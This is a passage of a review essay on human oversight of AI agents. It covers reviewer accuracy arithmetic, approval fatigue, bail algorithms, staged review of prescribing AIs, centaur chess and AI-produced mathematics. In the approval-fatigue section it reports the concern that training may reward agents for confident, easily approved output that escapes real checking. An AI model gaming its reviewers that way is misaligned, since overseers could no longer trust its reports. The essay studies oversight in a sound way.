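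The agent might also have improved by trying again, but only with a way to tell which attempt was right. If each attempt has an independent 30% chance of success, at least one of three will succeed 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³). But the agent has to submit one of them, and if it can't tell which is right, its score stays at 30%. The other 36 points come from recognising the right attempt, which takes a knowledgeable person, an automatic test or an answer key.

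The helper's knowledge is a leak if a user wouldn't have it in ordinary work. A client knows which logo she likes, so an experiment can fairly let her tell the designer. But letting a helper see the marking scheme is a leak, because no client has one.

*UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 322 real jobs that clients posted and paid for. The researchers all work for Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, which has a commercial interest in showing that AI works best alongside people. Experienced freelancers turn each job post into a checklist of 5 to 20 requirements, mark an agent's work against it, and explain each pass or fail. If the agent receives those comments and tries again, it is told which requirements it missed before its work is marked against the same checklist.

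The comments also contain less private information than one might expect from real jobs. Yi and colleagues chose simple, well-defined jobs, and the freelancers who assessed them couldn't see the original client's messages, so their feedback reflects a professional's reading of the job post rather than the client's private wishes. In a cleaner test, one expert would comment without seeing the checklist and another would do the marking.

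The objection applies unevenly to the other experiments.

| Experiment | Helper | What the helper had |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Simulated | Facts and requirements withheld from the agent |
| *ProSoftArena* | Real expert | The ability to do the task by hand |
| Li and colleagues | Real contributors, working in advance | Methods for a type of task, screened for answers |
| Wang and colleagues | Real worker | The ability to find the right files |

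The simulated partner had the most direct access to the criteria for success. That is realistic when it plays an airline customer who knows which cabin she wants, but less so when it plays a programmer's colleague who knows every hidden requirement. Neither that experiment nor *ProSoftArena* included a condition in which the agent got a second try or a bare prompt to check its work. In the bargaining experiments by Pan and colleagues, a simulated user who sent only stock phrases did not help, so extra messages alone don't always improve results.

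The strongest evidence for retries comes from *Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which used GPT-6 Luna, a model from autumn 2026, on 83 SkillsBench tasks. An agent wrote guidance, saw how another agent performed with it, looked for the cause of each failure and revised the guidance. It tested up to four versions per task.

| Guidance | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 45.5% |
| Written by the agent, without trials | 42.9% |
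| Supplied by people | 56.4% |
| Written by the agent and revised through scored trials | 60.7% |

*Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) warns that the benchmark's tasks have changed between versions, so these figures aren't directly comparable with those of Li and colleagues. Within the experiment, repeated trials produced better results overall than people's guidance did. Guidance was still better in some fields, including cybersecurity (68.6% against 51.4%) and natural science (67.1% against 57.1%), but these contain only 7 and 14 tasks.

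An automatic check supplied the answers in the trials by scoring every attempt. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that their method works only where such a check is reliable. The method can therefore replace people's know-how and correction in much of programming, where tests are common. An agent could learn a client's taste in logos this way only if she scored every attempt, and asking her which logo she wanted would be quicker.

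## When review, approval and override change the outcome

A client who scores an agent's logos is telling it what she wants. People also check agents' work to catch mistakes. They can review it (examine it for faults), approve it or override it. The owner of the small firm approves when she consents to a batch of payments, and overrides when she reverses the agent's decision about an invoice. Review doesn't always affect the outcome, for example if the owner reads the list of payments after the money has gone.

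Organisations may want these checks to improve average results, to reduce the number of disasters, or to have a person who will answer for the result. A reviewer can succeed at one of these aims and fail at another.

### Accuracy and harm

Suppose the agent gets 99% of payments right. A reviewer catches half of its errors (a correction rate of 50%) but also blocks 5% of the correct payments (a spoiling rate of 5%). Joint accuracy is then 0.99 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.5, or 94.55%, about 4.5 points below the agent's accuracy without review. Suppose also that blocking a correct payment costs the firm $5 in phone calls, while an error by the agent costs $1,000, 200 times as much.

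| Per 10,000 payments | Agent alone | Agent with reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's errors that go through | 100 | 50 |
| Sound payments blocked | 0 | 495 |
| Total mistakes | 100 | 545 |
| Cost of mistakes | $100,000 | $52,475 |

With the reviewer, the firm makes more than five times as many mistakes and loses about half as much money. In general, a reviewer reduces the expected loss if

C > ha / (r(1 − a)),

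where C is the cost of an AI error divided by the cost of a spoiled answer, a is the AI's accuracy, h the spoiling rate and r the correction rate. In this example C only has to exceed 9.9. At a cost ratio of 200, even a reviewer who caught 3% of the agent's errors would save the firm a little, before counting their wages.

The calculation assumes that all the agent's errors are equally harmful. A reviewer who catches misspelt names but misses a forged invoice may have a correction rate of 50% and still prevent very little harm. The calculation also assumes that little harm is done when a reviewer spoils a correct answer, which is true if a payment is delayed but not if a doctor wrongly cancels a treatment.

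To catch serious errors, a reviewer needs enough time, information that doesn't come from the AI, the ability to recognise an error, and the power to stop the action before it does harm.

### Time to look

In June 2025, a software company told its engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of its developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The study counted pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that a colleague normally reviews before they take effect. By the end, the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them.

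People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and commented on 21%, down from about 39%. Automated reviewers covered 84%, up from about 19%. The typical human reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. People seem to have kept up their usual amount of careful reviewing and approved much of the extra work with little scrutiny, though a silent approval doesn't prove that nobody read the code. By these figures, the number of pull requests with a human comment still rose by about two thirds, but the total number of pull requests rose faster.

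The code didn't get noticeably worse. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Automated reviewers may have caught problems that people no longer looked for. He and colleagues warn that these measures miss many defects, outages and code that becomes hard to maintain. They take their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, so a slow decline remains possible. The study also covered only one company, with unlimited AI budgets and many new projects, so code review may have changed differently elsewhere.

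### Recognising an error

Time does little to help a reviewer who can't tell that something is wrong. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* reports three studies in which employees of a large technology firm checked a web-browsing agent, with 12 participants in each study.

In the first study, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. The most common error, which occurred six times, was that the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer. Spotting an error and correcting it are separate skills, so a reviewer who can only spot errors can reject a bad result without being able to replace it.

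The second study compared three ways of summarising the agent's work. Participants recognised wrong answers 39% of the time when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% of the time when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed between the summaries. But participants who accepted wrong answers often said they did so because the agent's process looked reasonable.

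For the third study, the researchers built a display organized around requirements and assumptions and compared it with the agent's ordinary record of its steps. Participants judged 77% of answers correctly with the new display and 73% with the old one. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either display, and that the gain came entirely from rejecting two fewer right answers. When they missed an error, they rated their confidence at 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old one. The new display's row of green ticks may have reassured them. Twelve people are too few to rule out a real improvement, but a clearer display evidently doesn't guarantee one.

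Participants caught 54% of the errors, which would be more than enough in the payments example. But they had about four minutes for each answer and knew the study was about finding errors. Several said they wouldn't take as much trouble in everyday life.

### Information the algorithm lacks

American judges who set bail decide whether a defendant may go home before trial and on what terms. Many see a risk score, which an algorithm calculates from the defendant's record to predict whether the defendant will miss a court date or commit a new offence. Judges also have information that the algorithm lacks, so they are well placed to improve on its predictions.

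Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, tested whether judges in a large mid-Atlantic city improved on the algorithm. Judges who release fewer people see less misconduct, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80 of 100 defendants, for example, they compared that with releasing the 80 who had the lowest risk scores. Nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released, but the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so the researchers could estimate this from what happened when other judges released similar people.

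On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, while the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges chose whom to override no better than chance.

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the rest, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They seem to have differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became more likely to jail low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which somebody else had committed a serious violent offence while awaiting trial. Extra information therefore seems to help only people who can tell which of it matters. A court that wanted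 to let only its best judges override the algorithm would have to track their results, because it couldn't identify them by how often they override.

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, was more favourable to human judgement. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed 1,891 hearings at which a judge either did or didn't receive an algorithm's scores and recommendation. The judge's decisions matched the recommendation in about 70% of cases when the judge hadn't seen it and 75% when the judge had, and seeing it did not reduce the judge's mistakes. But the algorithm alone would have done worse than the judge at predicting missed court dates and new violent crime.

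The two studies measure different things, which probably explains part of the disagreement. In Dane County, the algorithm recommended cash bail in 36% of the hearings without scores, while the judge imposed it in 25%. Much of the algorithm's disadvantage came from recommending cash bail for people who wouldn't have offended. Angelova and colleagues hold the release rate fixed, which removes that kind of difference and tests only how well judges and algorithms rank defendants by risk. A judge can rank people worse than an algorithm and still make better decisions if the algorithm's threshold is too strict.

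*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* describes a field experiment at a European savings bank in which a human banker had the final say over an AI's investment advice. The banker's overrides did not make the advice less efficient, although critics of human oversight had feared they would.

### Power to act in time

In August 2024, the Chinese online retailer Alibaba tested live human intervention on its shopping platform Taobao. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment, in which the company randomly assigned 647 customer service workers to two groups. For 17 days, 302 workers supervised an AI agent while it answered customers with standard problems, and these workers handled all other chats themselves. The other 345 handled every chat without the agent.

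A supervisor could take over from the agent at any time. A monitoring program also handed chats over when the problem was beyond the agent's abilities (a technical escalation) or the customer seemed frustrated or distrustful (an emotional escalation). Wang and colleagues compared each kind of chat with similar ones that workers handled from the start. Ratings run from 1 to 5, and a repeat contact means the customer came back about the same problem within a week.

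| Who ended up handling the chat | Share of agent's chats | Length | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person, after technical escalation | 44% | +19% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Person, after emotional escalation | 9% | +41% | +6 points | −0.93 |
| Person, on their own initiative | 12% | +10% | −3 points (uncertain) | −0.52 |
| Agent throughout | 35% | −65% | No clear change | −0.86 |

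Workers rescued the technical failures but not the emotional ones, which reached them late in the conversation. They also put less effort into the emotional cases, replying more slowly, sending fewer messages, asking for less information and offering fewer solutions, though they were about as sympathetic as in other chats. Wang and colleagues suggest that workers saw these customers as lost causes. The pay scheme may have contributed, because quality affected workers' pay for the chats they handled themselves, while pay for the agent's chats appears to have depended only on volume.

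Workers who stepped in on their own initiative did so earlier and got better results. This suggests that early intervention helps, but Alibaba didn't randomise when workers intervened. The researchers matched chats on twelve characteristics, such as the type of problem and the customer's history, but they couldn't match on how angry a customer would have become. Some customers in the emotional group would probably have given a human worker low ratings too. No group used the agent without supervision, so the experiment can't measure how much the supervisors added overall.

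Supervising the agent unexpectedly improved the same workers' other chats, which became slightly shorter and earned ratings 0.09 points higher, apparently because workers switched away from them less often. Across all chats, the agent made service about 3% faster with no significant change in quality.

### Someone to answer for the result

Approval also gives people someone to hold responsible. Two studies of bail suggest that people who are held responsible may protect themselves rather than check more carefully.

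Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared cases in which judges did and didn't receive an algorithm's recommendation. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. This fits the idea that a recommendation makes a mistake less damaging for the judge, who can point to the algorithm if a released defendant commits a crime.

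Public scrutiny seems to have a similar effect. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Afterwards they went back to their usual behaviour, and misconduct hardly changed. Accountability affected decisions in both studies, but the one that measured whether decisions got better found no improvement.

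### Approval fatigue

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the design of AI agents wears out the people who oversee them. Users must judge each action an agent proposes while pursuing their own goal, and the agent produces plans and explanations faster than anyone can read them. Most requests are harmless, so people learn to approve them quickly. Over time, people who no longer do the underlying work also lose the skill they need to judge it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation, in which operators become less prepared for a machine's rare failures as the machine does more of the work.

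They also describe how careless approval could lead to more of it. Developers may treat users' approval as a sign of success when they train the next model. If tired users approve anything that reads smoothly, training could reward agents for writing confident summaries and simple plans that are easy to approve without checking.

Their paper argues a position and reports no experiment. Much of its evidence comes from older kinds of automation and from programmers' accounts of their own work, and nobody has yet measured the possible loop through training. Silent approvals increased at He and colleagues' company, which fits the first part of the argument, but a shortage of time would explain the increase as well as fatigue would.

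Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that users will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines, by arguing that agents take actions for people to authorise, whereas search engines return pages for people to judge. They also doubt that better displays are enough, and the study of web-browsing agents tends to support that doubt. They propose changes to the job as well as the software, such as breaks, regular practice without AI, and reviewers who gain nothing from approving. They also propose that people record their own view before seeing the agent's, although this produced no gain in accuracy in the heart-sound and radiology experiments.

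The most useful proposal is probably to plant known errors in the agent's work and count how many the reviewer catches. If the agent is 99% accurate, a firm has to wait about 2,000 cases for 20 errors to occur naturally, and it may never learn of the ones everybody missed. The firm can plant 20 errors in a week. The estimate is still rough, because a reviewer who catches 10 of the 20 could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 30% to 70%.

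Anthropic also acknowledges in *Trustworthy agents* that users sometimes stop paying attention to repeated approval prompts when a task takes dozens of actions. Its products therefore let users permanently allow some actions, such as reading a calendar, and still require approval for others, such as sending an invitation. In Claude Code, users can also review and edit the agent's whole plan before it starts. Resilient Cyber reports that Anthropic's researchers want regulators to ask whether people can effectively monitor an agent and step in, instead of requiring approval for every action.

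Some arithmetic supports Anthropic here. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions a day, four of which are hard to undo, and its user has 40 minutes to check them. The user would have 12 seconds per action if every action needed approval, but ten minutes per action if only those four did. Errors in those four are also likely to do the most harm.

This works only if someone can say in advance which actions are dangerous. An agent can do serious harm through a series of small steps that each look safe. Approving the plan can also miss errors. Participants in the web-browsing study accepted wrong answers because the agent's approach seemed sensible. The case against approving every action is strong, but Anthropic hasn't shown that approving plans catches more harmful errors.

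### Loosening review in stages

In October 2026, Utah approved a pilot that lets an AI from Nolla Health issue initial prescriptions for acne from a short list of skin treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of review, in which doctors check the AI closely at first and less closely once it has a track record.

| Patients | What a physician does | What this can achieve |
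|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription | Stops a bad prescription before the patient gets it |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews decisions afterwards | Limits the harm from a bad prescription |
| After the 500th | Checks a weekly sample | Shows whether errors are becoming more common |

The first stages can reveal common errors but not rare ones. If the AI makes a serious error with a share p of patients, the chance of seeing none among n patients is (1 − p)ⁿ. At an error rate of 3%, the chance of seeing no serious errors in 100 patients is about 5%, so seeing none makes a rate above 3% unlikely. Seeing none in 500 patients makes a rate above 0.6% unlikely. An error that affects one patient in a thousand would more likely than not be missed even with 500 patients. These calculations assume that the physicians recognise every error and that later patients resemble the early ones.

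For acne creams, this may be enough, since most mistakes do little harm and the patient can stop using the cream. Utah's earlier pilot has higher stakes because it lets an AI from Doctronic renew prescriptions for chronic conditions. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a physician verifies the first 250 renewals in each class of drug and about 10% after that. After the first 250, there is therefore about a one in ten chance that a physician will see a bad renewal. Bressman's *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (2026) calls this approach a flawed regulatory playbook.

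A staged scheme also needs a way to return to full review, because a change of model can make the early record out of date. The physicians would then have to check everything again for a while.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. According to Mitchell and colleagues, overseers under the Act should be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's output, stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on it, and disregard or reverse its decisions. The Act doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision.

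This duty does not apply yet, because the EU amended the Act in 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the rules for uses on the Act's high-risk list, such as hiring and credit scoring, will now apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. The rules for AI built into products already subject to EU safety law follow in August 2028. The amendment did not change the oversight duty, and the lawyer Vera Lúcia Raposo argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the amendment mostly provided extra time.

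Article 14 covers a reviewer's power to intervene and, to some extent, their ability to recognise an error. It sets no limit on how many cases one person may oversee, so a company could give its reviewers the right controls but too little time to use them. Mitchell and colleagues similarly complain that such rules list what overseers must do but barely address whether people can realistically do it.

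## Whether the human contribution shrinks as models improve

Utah's pilot reduces doctors' checks as the AI builds a track record, which makes sense if a reviewer has less to add once a system has proved reliable. Some people expect human review to add less in most kinds of work as models improve. They argue that better models make fewer errors, and that the remaining errors are harder to spot because training has removed the obvious ones. People who seldom do the work themselves also lose the skill to judge it.

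Reviewers have less to add as an AI becomes more accurate. A perfect reviewer can raise accuracy by 20 percentage points if the AI is right 80% of the time, but by only one point if it is right 99% of the time. Real reviewers also change some right answers to wrong ones, which does more damage the more accurate the AI is. They also get less practice at spotting errors as the AI improves. Someone who checks 100 cases a week sees about ten errors a week from an AI that is 90% accurate, but only about one every ten weeks from an AI that is 99.9% accurate.

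### Longer and vaguer tasks

The usual reply is that people give better models harder jobs. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and one wrong step ruins the job, its chance of completing a job of n steps is pⁿ.

| | Right on each step | Steps | Completes the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old agent | 99% | 100 | 37% |
| New agent, same job | 99.9% | 100 | 90% |
| New agent, longer job | 99.9% | 1,000 | 37% |

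An agent that makes a tenth as many errors per step as its predecessor still fails just as often when the job is ten times as long, and each failure wastes more work. People therefore need to rescue jobs less often only if reliability improves faster than jobs get longer.

Longer jobs also leave more choices open. A designer who guesses each of a client's preferences correctly 70% of the time will get ten of them all right only 3% of the time, so asking the client matters more on longer jobs.

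Evidence from Anthropic's staff only partly supports this reply. *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* estimates that the complexity of tasks in Claude Code rose from 3.2 to 3.8 on a five-point scale between February and August 2025. Over the same months, employees sent a third fewer messages per task. They took on harder work but gave less input on each task, though each remaining message may have mattered more.

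### Chess teams in the 2000s

Chess players have worked with programs stronger than themselves for over twenty years. Garry Kasparov, the world champion, lost a match to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997 and the next year introduced "advanced chess", in which each player consults a chess program. Eight "freestyle" tournaments between 2005 and 2008 allowed any combination of people and programs. Shoresh and Loewenstein (2024) report in *Modeling the Centaur* that mixed teams, known as centaurs, consistently finished first, although programs alone were already stronger than any human.

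The people on these teams didn't need to be great players. Two amateurs, playing as ZackS, won the first tournament. In *When Humans Add Negative Value*, Nielsen (2025) writes that they played whatever move the software recommended. But in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, a review of chess research, Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026) write that Kasparov credited skill at coordinating several engines. Kasparov's explanation is more plausible, because a team that only copied an engine would have had no advantage over anyone else running the same one.

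Whether the teams' moves were better than the engines' depends on the measure. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* compared 850 freestyle performances with about as many by engines from the same years, using Stockfish 4, a later and stronger engine, to evaluate the moves. Freestyle teams took 85 of the top 100 places for how often they chose the move Stockfish rated best. Their mistakes were slightly larger on average than the engines', though some of the engines had more time to calculate.

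Shoresh and Loewenstein used simulated chess teams to study how a gap in strength between partners affects the team. They paired Maia, a program trained to play like a strong human amateur, with Leela, an engine that learned by playing against itself. When the two disagreed, a "manager" chose between their moves. The scores below come from games against an older version of Stockfish, with 1 for a win and 0.5 for a draw.

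| Team | Average score |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.35 |
| Maia alone | 0.40 |
| Both, with a strong chess engine as manager | up to 0.50 |
| Both, with a manager trained on the team's results | 0.54 |
| Both, with a manager that can simulate the opponent's replies | 0.80 |

The trained manager did better than the chess expert, which suggests that recognizing when each partner is reliable can matter more than knowing the subject. Shoresh and Loewenstein then replaced Leela with stronger versions and left Maia unchanged. Both realistic managers still produced a gain when the gap in strength between the partners was moderate, but neither did when it was large. The manager that could simulate the opponent still produced a gain then, by using Maia's moves sparingly. So even a much weaker partner could improve play, but only in a few positions, which the realistic managers couldn't identify.

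### What happened as engines improved

By 2017, an engine playing alone had won a freestyle chess tournament in which the best team of humans and engines came third. The clearest later evidence comes from correspondence chess, in which players have days to consider a move and may use engines.

In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) describes how a hard-working player could once find strong moves that the software missed. In one game, the engines of the time favoured castling because it kept an extra pawn, although the resulting endgame was a draw. Edwards moved a rook instead, which led to a winning endgame too far ahead for the engines to calculate. Neural-network engines made such discoveries much rarer. Edwards won the 32nd world championship with only two more wins than losses, and one of those wins came from a clerical error.

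Nobody won a game by better play in the next final, which ended in August 2025. *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025) records 126 draws and ten wins. All ten wins were awarded because one player had died, and the ten opponents who received them shared the title.

The tournament shows that even the world's best correspondence players could no longer turn whatever they added to their engines' play into wins. The draws don't prove that the players added nothing, because well-played chess seems to end in a draw, so a good human idea might not change the result. The tournament also can't show whether a person made the engine's play better or worse, because both sides had engines and no engine competed alone.

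Software also took over some of the work of coordinating engines. Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) describes a program that combines up to ten AI systems with different strategies and switches to another when one gets stuck. The program was based on AlphaZero and played better than AlphaZero alone.

In chess, the human contribution changed in kind before it shrank. Ciancarini and Pareschi cite a 2023 study by Krakowski and colleagues, who found that once players had strong engines, chess ability became a poorer predictor of results, and skill at choosing and configuring the engines began to matter. But chess can't show whether people remain useful for setting goals, because its rules already define winning.

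### Mathematics and cryptography in 2026

In mathematics, people still have to decide what to prove, but OpenAI's work during 2026 shows them dropping out of most of the other steps. In February, its staff guided models by hand through First Proof, a set of ten research problems whose solutions mathematicians had kept unpublished. OpenAI first thought its answer to the second problem was probably right, then concluded from the organisers' commentary and outside analysis that it was wrong (OpenAI, 2026). According to The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research*, OpenAI later replaced this "chaotic sprint" with a simple prompting strategy.

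In August, an OpenAI model found new results on ten problems using about $2,000 of computing in total. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that people then used the model to prepare the manuscripts, and the model translated each argument into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs.

The October results took even less human work. OpenAI gave a different, unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, 372 of them. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that nearly every manuscript came from one prompt to one agent. A person edited one manuscript, on the Riemann zeta function, to make it easier to read.

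Anthropic's results that year involved people to different degrees:

- **The HAWK attack.** One researcher worked with a Claude model for 60 hours to find an attack on HAWK, a proposed US standard for digital signatures that can resist quantum computers. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the attack effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years without finding it.
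- **Fermat's Last Theorem.** One researcher directed dozens of agents, which wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days, as Anthropic reports in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026). Mathematicians had already proved the theorem in the 1990s, so the agents' job was to put a proof into a form that a computer could check.
- **The 3-SAT algorithm.** 3-SAT asks whether any assignment of true and false can satisfy a list of logical conditions. Many computer scientists believed that the time needed must grow exponentially with the number of variables. A Claude model found the core of a faster algorithm without human input, according to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026).

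The 3-SAT result shows that a model can sometimes make the central discovery alone. The HAWK and Fermat results show how much one person can achieve with AI. They don't isolate that person's contribution, which would require another run with the same model and no researcher.

### Choosing the problems and checking the answers

The choice of problem gave the HAWK attack much of its value. An equally clever attack on a scheme that nobody planned to use would have mattered far less. But choosing HAWK didn't require the skill needed to find the attack, since the scheme was already a public candidate for a standard.

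Cheap attempts also make it less important to choose well among known problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the computing cost very roughly at $100 to $1,000 per result. If failed attempts cost about the same, trying all 4,000 problems would cost $400,000 to $4 million, which a large company could afford. AI systems can also help to choose. Leech and colleagues count 90 of the results among the top 500 open problems on a list that AI systems had ranked by importance.

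People had still done a great deal before the model started. Mathematicians had stated many of these problems precisely and explained why they mattered, sometimes decades earlier, which made the problems unusually suitable for a single prompt. A company that asks an agent to "improve customer service" has no such precise statement of its problem to give it.

Only ten of the proofs came with their prompts, which makes it hard to judge what people contributed to the rest. A prompt might contain only the problem or also suggest the method that solves it. An independent group of mathematicians advising OpenAI had asked AI companies to publish the prompts, time and computing cost behind each result.

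Checking matters a lot when most attempts fail. The model made no publishable progress on 3,628 problems, about nine in ten. If it had offered a false proof for each of them and the checks had let 2% through, about 73 false proofs would have joined the 372 genuine results, making up roughly one in six of the total.

A computer can do much of this checking. By 10 October, 42% of the results had complete Lean proofs. Someone still has to confirm that the statement in Lean is the one mathematicians wanted to prove, because a small mistake in a definition can turn a hard problem into an easy one. Nobody had confirmed this for the October results when Leech and colleagues wrote about them four days after release. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that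 two others relied on. Another 14 papers needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues call normal for research at this level.

These results fit poorly with the mathematician Terence Tao's vision of "big mathematics", in which people keep the creative parts and AI does most of the technical work (described in June; quoted in Willison, 2026). In October, the model supplied the arguments as well as the technical work. Most of the results were general proofs, and only 21% were counterexamples, which a model might find by searching through many cases. Posing the problems was the only creative work that clearly remained with people, and they had done much of it before the model existed.

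### Loss of skill

People can check an AI's work only if they know enough to recognise a mistake. Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that operators become less prepared for rare failures as a machine does more of the work, which implies that the most reliable systems may need the most investment in training. She also warned that the first operators of an automated plant rely on skills they learned by running it manually, which their successors may never acquire.

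*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, found signs of such a loss among experienced doctors. It compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres began using AI to help find growths. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% afterwards. Given the margin of error, the six-point fall could be as small as about 2 points or as large as about 10.

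The fall is large enough to matter to patients, but the study didn't randomly assign doctors to use AI, so changes in the patients or the doctors' workload may have contributed. The result also covers only work done without AI, so it doesn't show that patients did worse when the AI was on.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026) gives better evidence about learning, from a randomised experiment. Shen and Tamkin had 52 programmers, most early in their careers, learn an unfamiliar software library with or without an AI assistant. On a test taken without AI, those who had used the assistant averaged 50%, against 67% for the others. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, the skill that a reviewer of AI-written code needs most. The students in *(Im)Paired Programming* likewise understood their code less well when agents helped write it. But Shen and Tamkin's experiment covered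 one short session and did not measure whether people lost skills they already had.

Anthropic's engineers describe the same worry as a "paradox of supervision", because supervising Claude requires the coding skills that using Claude may erode. One senior engineer relied on knowing what a right answer should look like, which they had learned by writing software "the hard way". Bainbridge made the same point about the first generation of operators. Other engineers weren't concerned, and one doubted that programming would ever return to the way it was before AI. These are opinions from interviews, and Anthropic didn't test anyone's skills.

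AI can also teach people new things. Ciancarini and Pareschi describe an experiment by Schut and colleagues (2025), who extracted unfamiliar chess ideas from AlphaZero and showed examples to four elite grandmasters, who then did better on test positions. The sample was very small, and the players studied the ideas deliberately, which people approving an agent's work usually don't do. How people use AI may therefore matter as much as how often they use it. A hospital or software company could have staff do some cases without AI for practice, as some of Anthropic's engineers already do.

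### Forecasts for human judgement

Nielsen expects human judgement to do more harm than good in a growing amount of work. Nielsen distinguishes judgement, which is choosing methods and assessing quality during a task, from agency, which is deciding what task to do. In this view, judgement is quickly losing value, but agency is not for now. Exceptional people may still improve an AI's work after most competent professionals have begun to make it worse.

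Much of Nielsen's evidence comes from studies like the hotel-review experiment and the GPT-4 diagnosis trial. In these studies, the question had a right answer and the AI usually had all the information it needed, so they don't show what happens when a person has facts that the AI lacks.

Nielsen also argues that a small gain in accuracy may not be worth the labour. In one example, an AI alone is right 95% of the time, and adding a person raises this to 96% but takes 30 minutes per case. That comes to 50 hours of work for each extra right answer. No shop would spend that much time to label a product correctly, but a hospital might do so to prevent a death.

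Ciancarini and Pareschi agree that a person who intervenes in the decisions of a much stronger AI has far more chances to spoil them than to improve them. But they expect people to remain valuable in setting objectives, choosing tools and handling exceptions. They are partly extrapolating from chess. Only seven of the 84 studies in their review measured whether people and AI together beat the better of the two, and none of those seven tested language models alone.

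Both sides therefore expect that correcting an AI's individual decisions will become less valuable. They disagree more about how long people will be needed for higher-level work. In 2025, Anthropic's engineers mostly kept design decisions and matters of "taste" for themselves, but they said the boundary between what they kept and what they delegated was shifting. Design and planning rose from 1% to 10% of their Claude Code use in six months.

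Some higher-level work is a skill that a model can learn, such as predicting which research problem will prove fruitful or which engine will handle a position best. People could lose their advantage in this work, as they did in chess. But when the owner of the small firm chooses whether to pay a struggling supplier early, she is deciding what she wants her firm to do. An agent that has read all her emails can guess her decision but can't make it more accurately than she does, because there is no separate right answer for it to predict.
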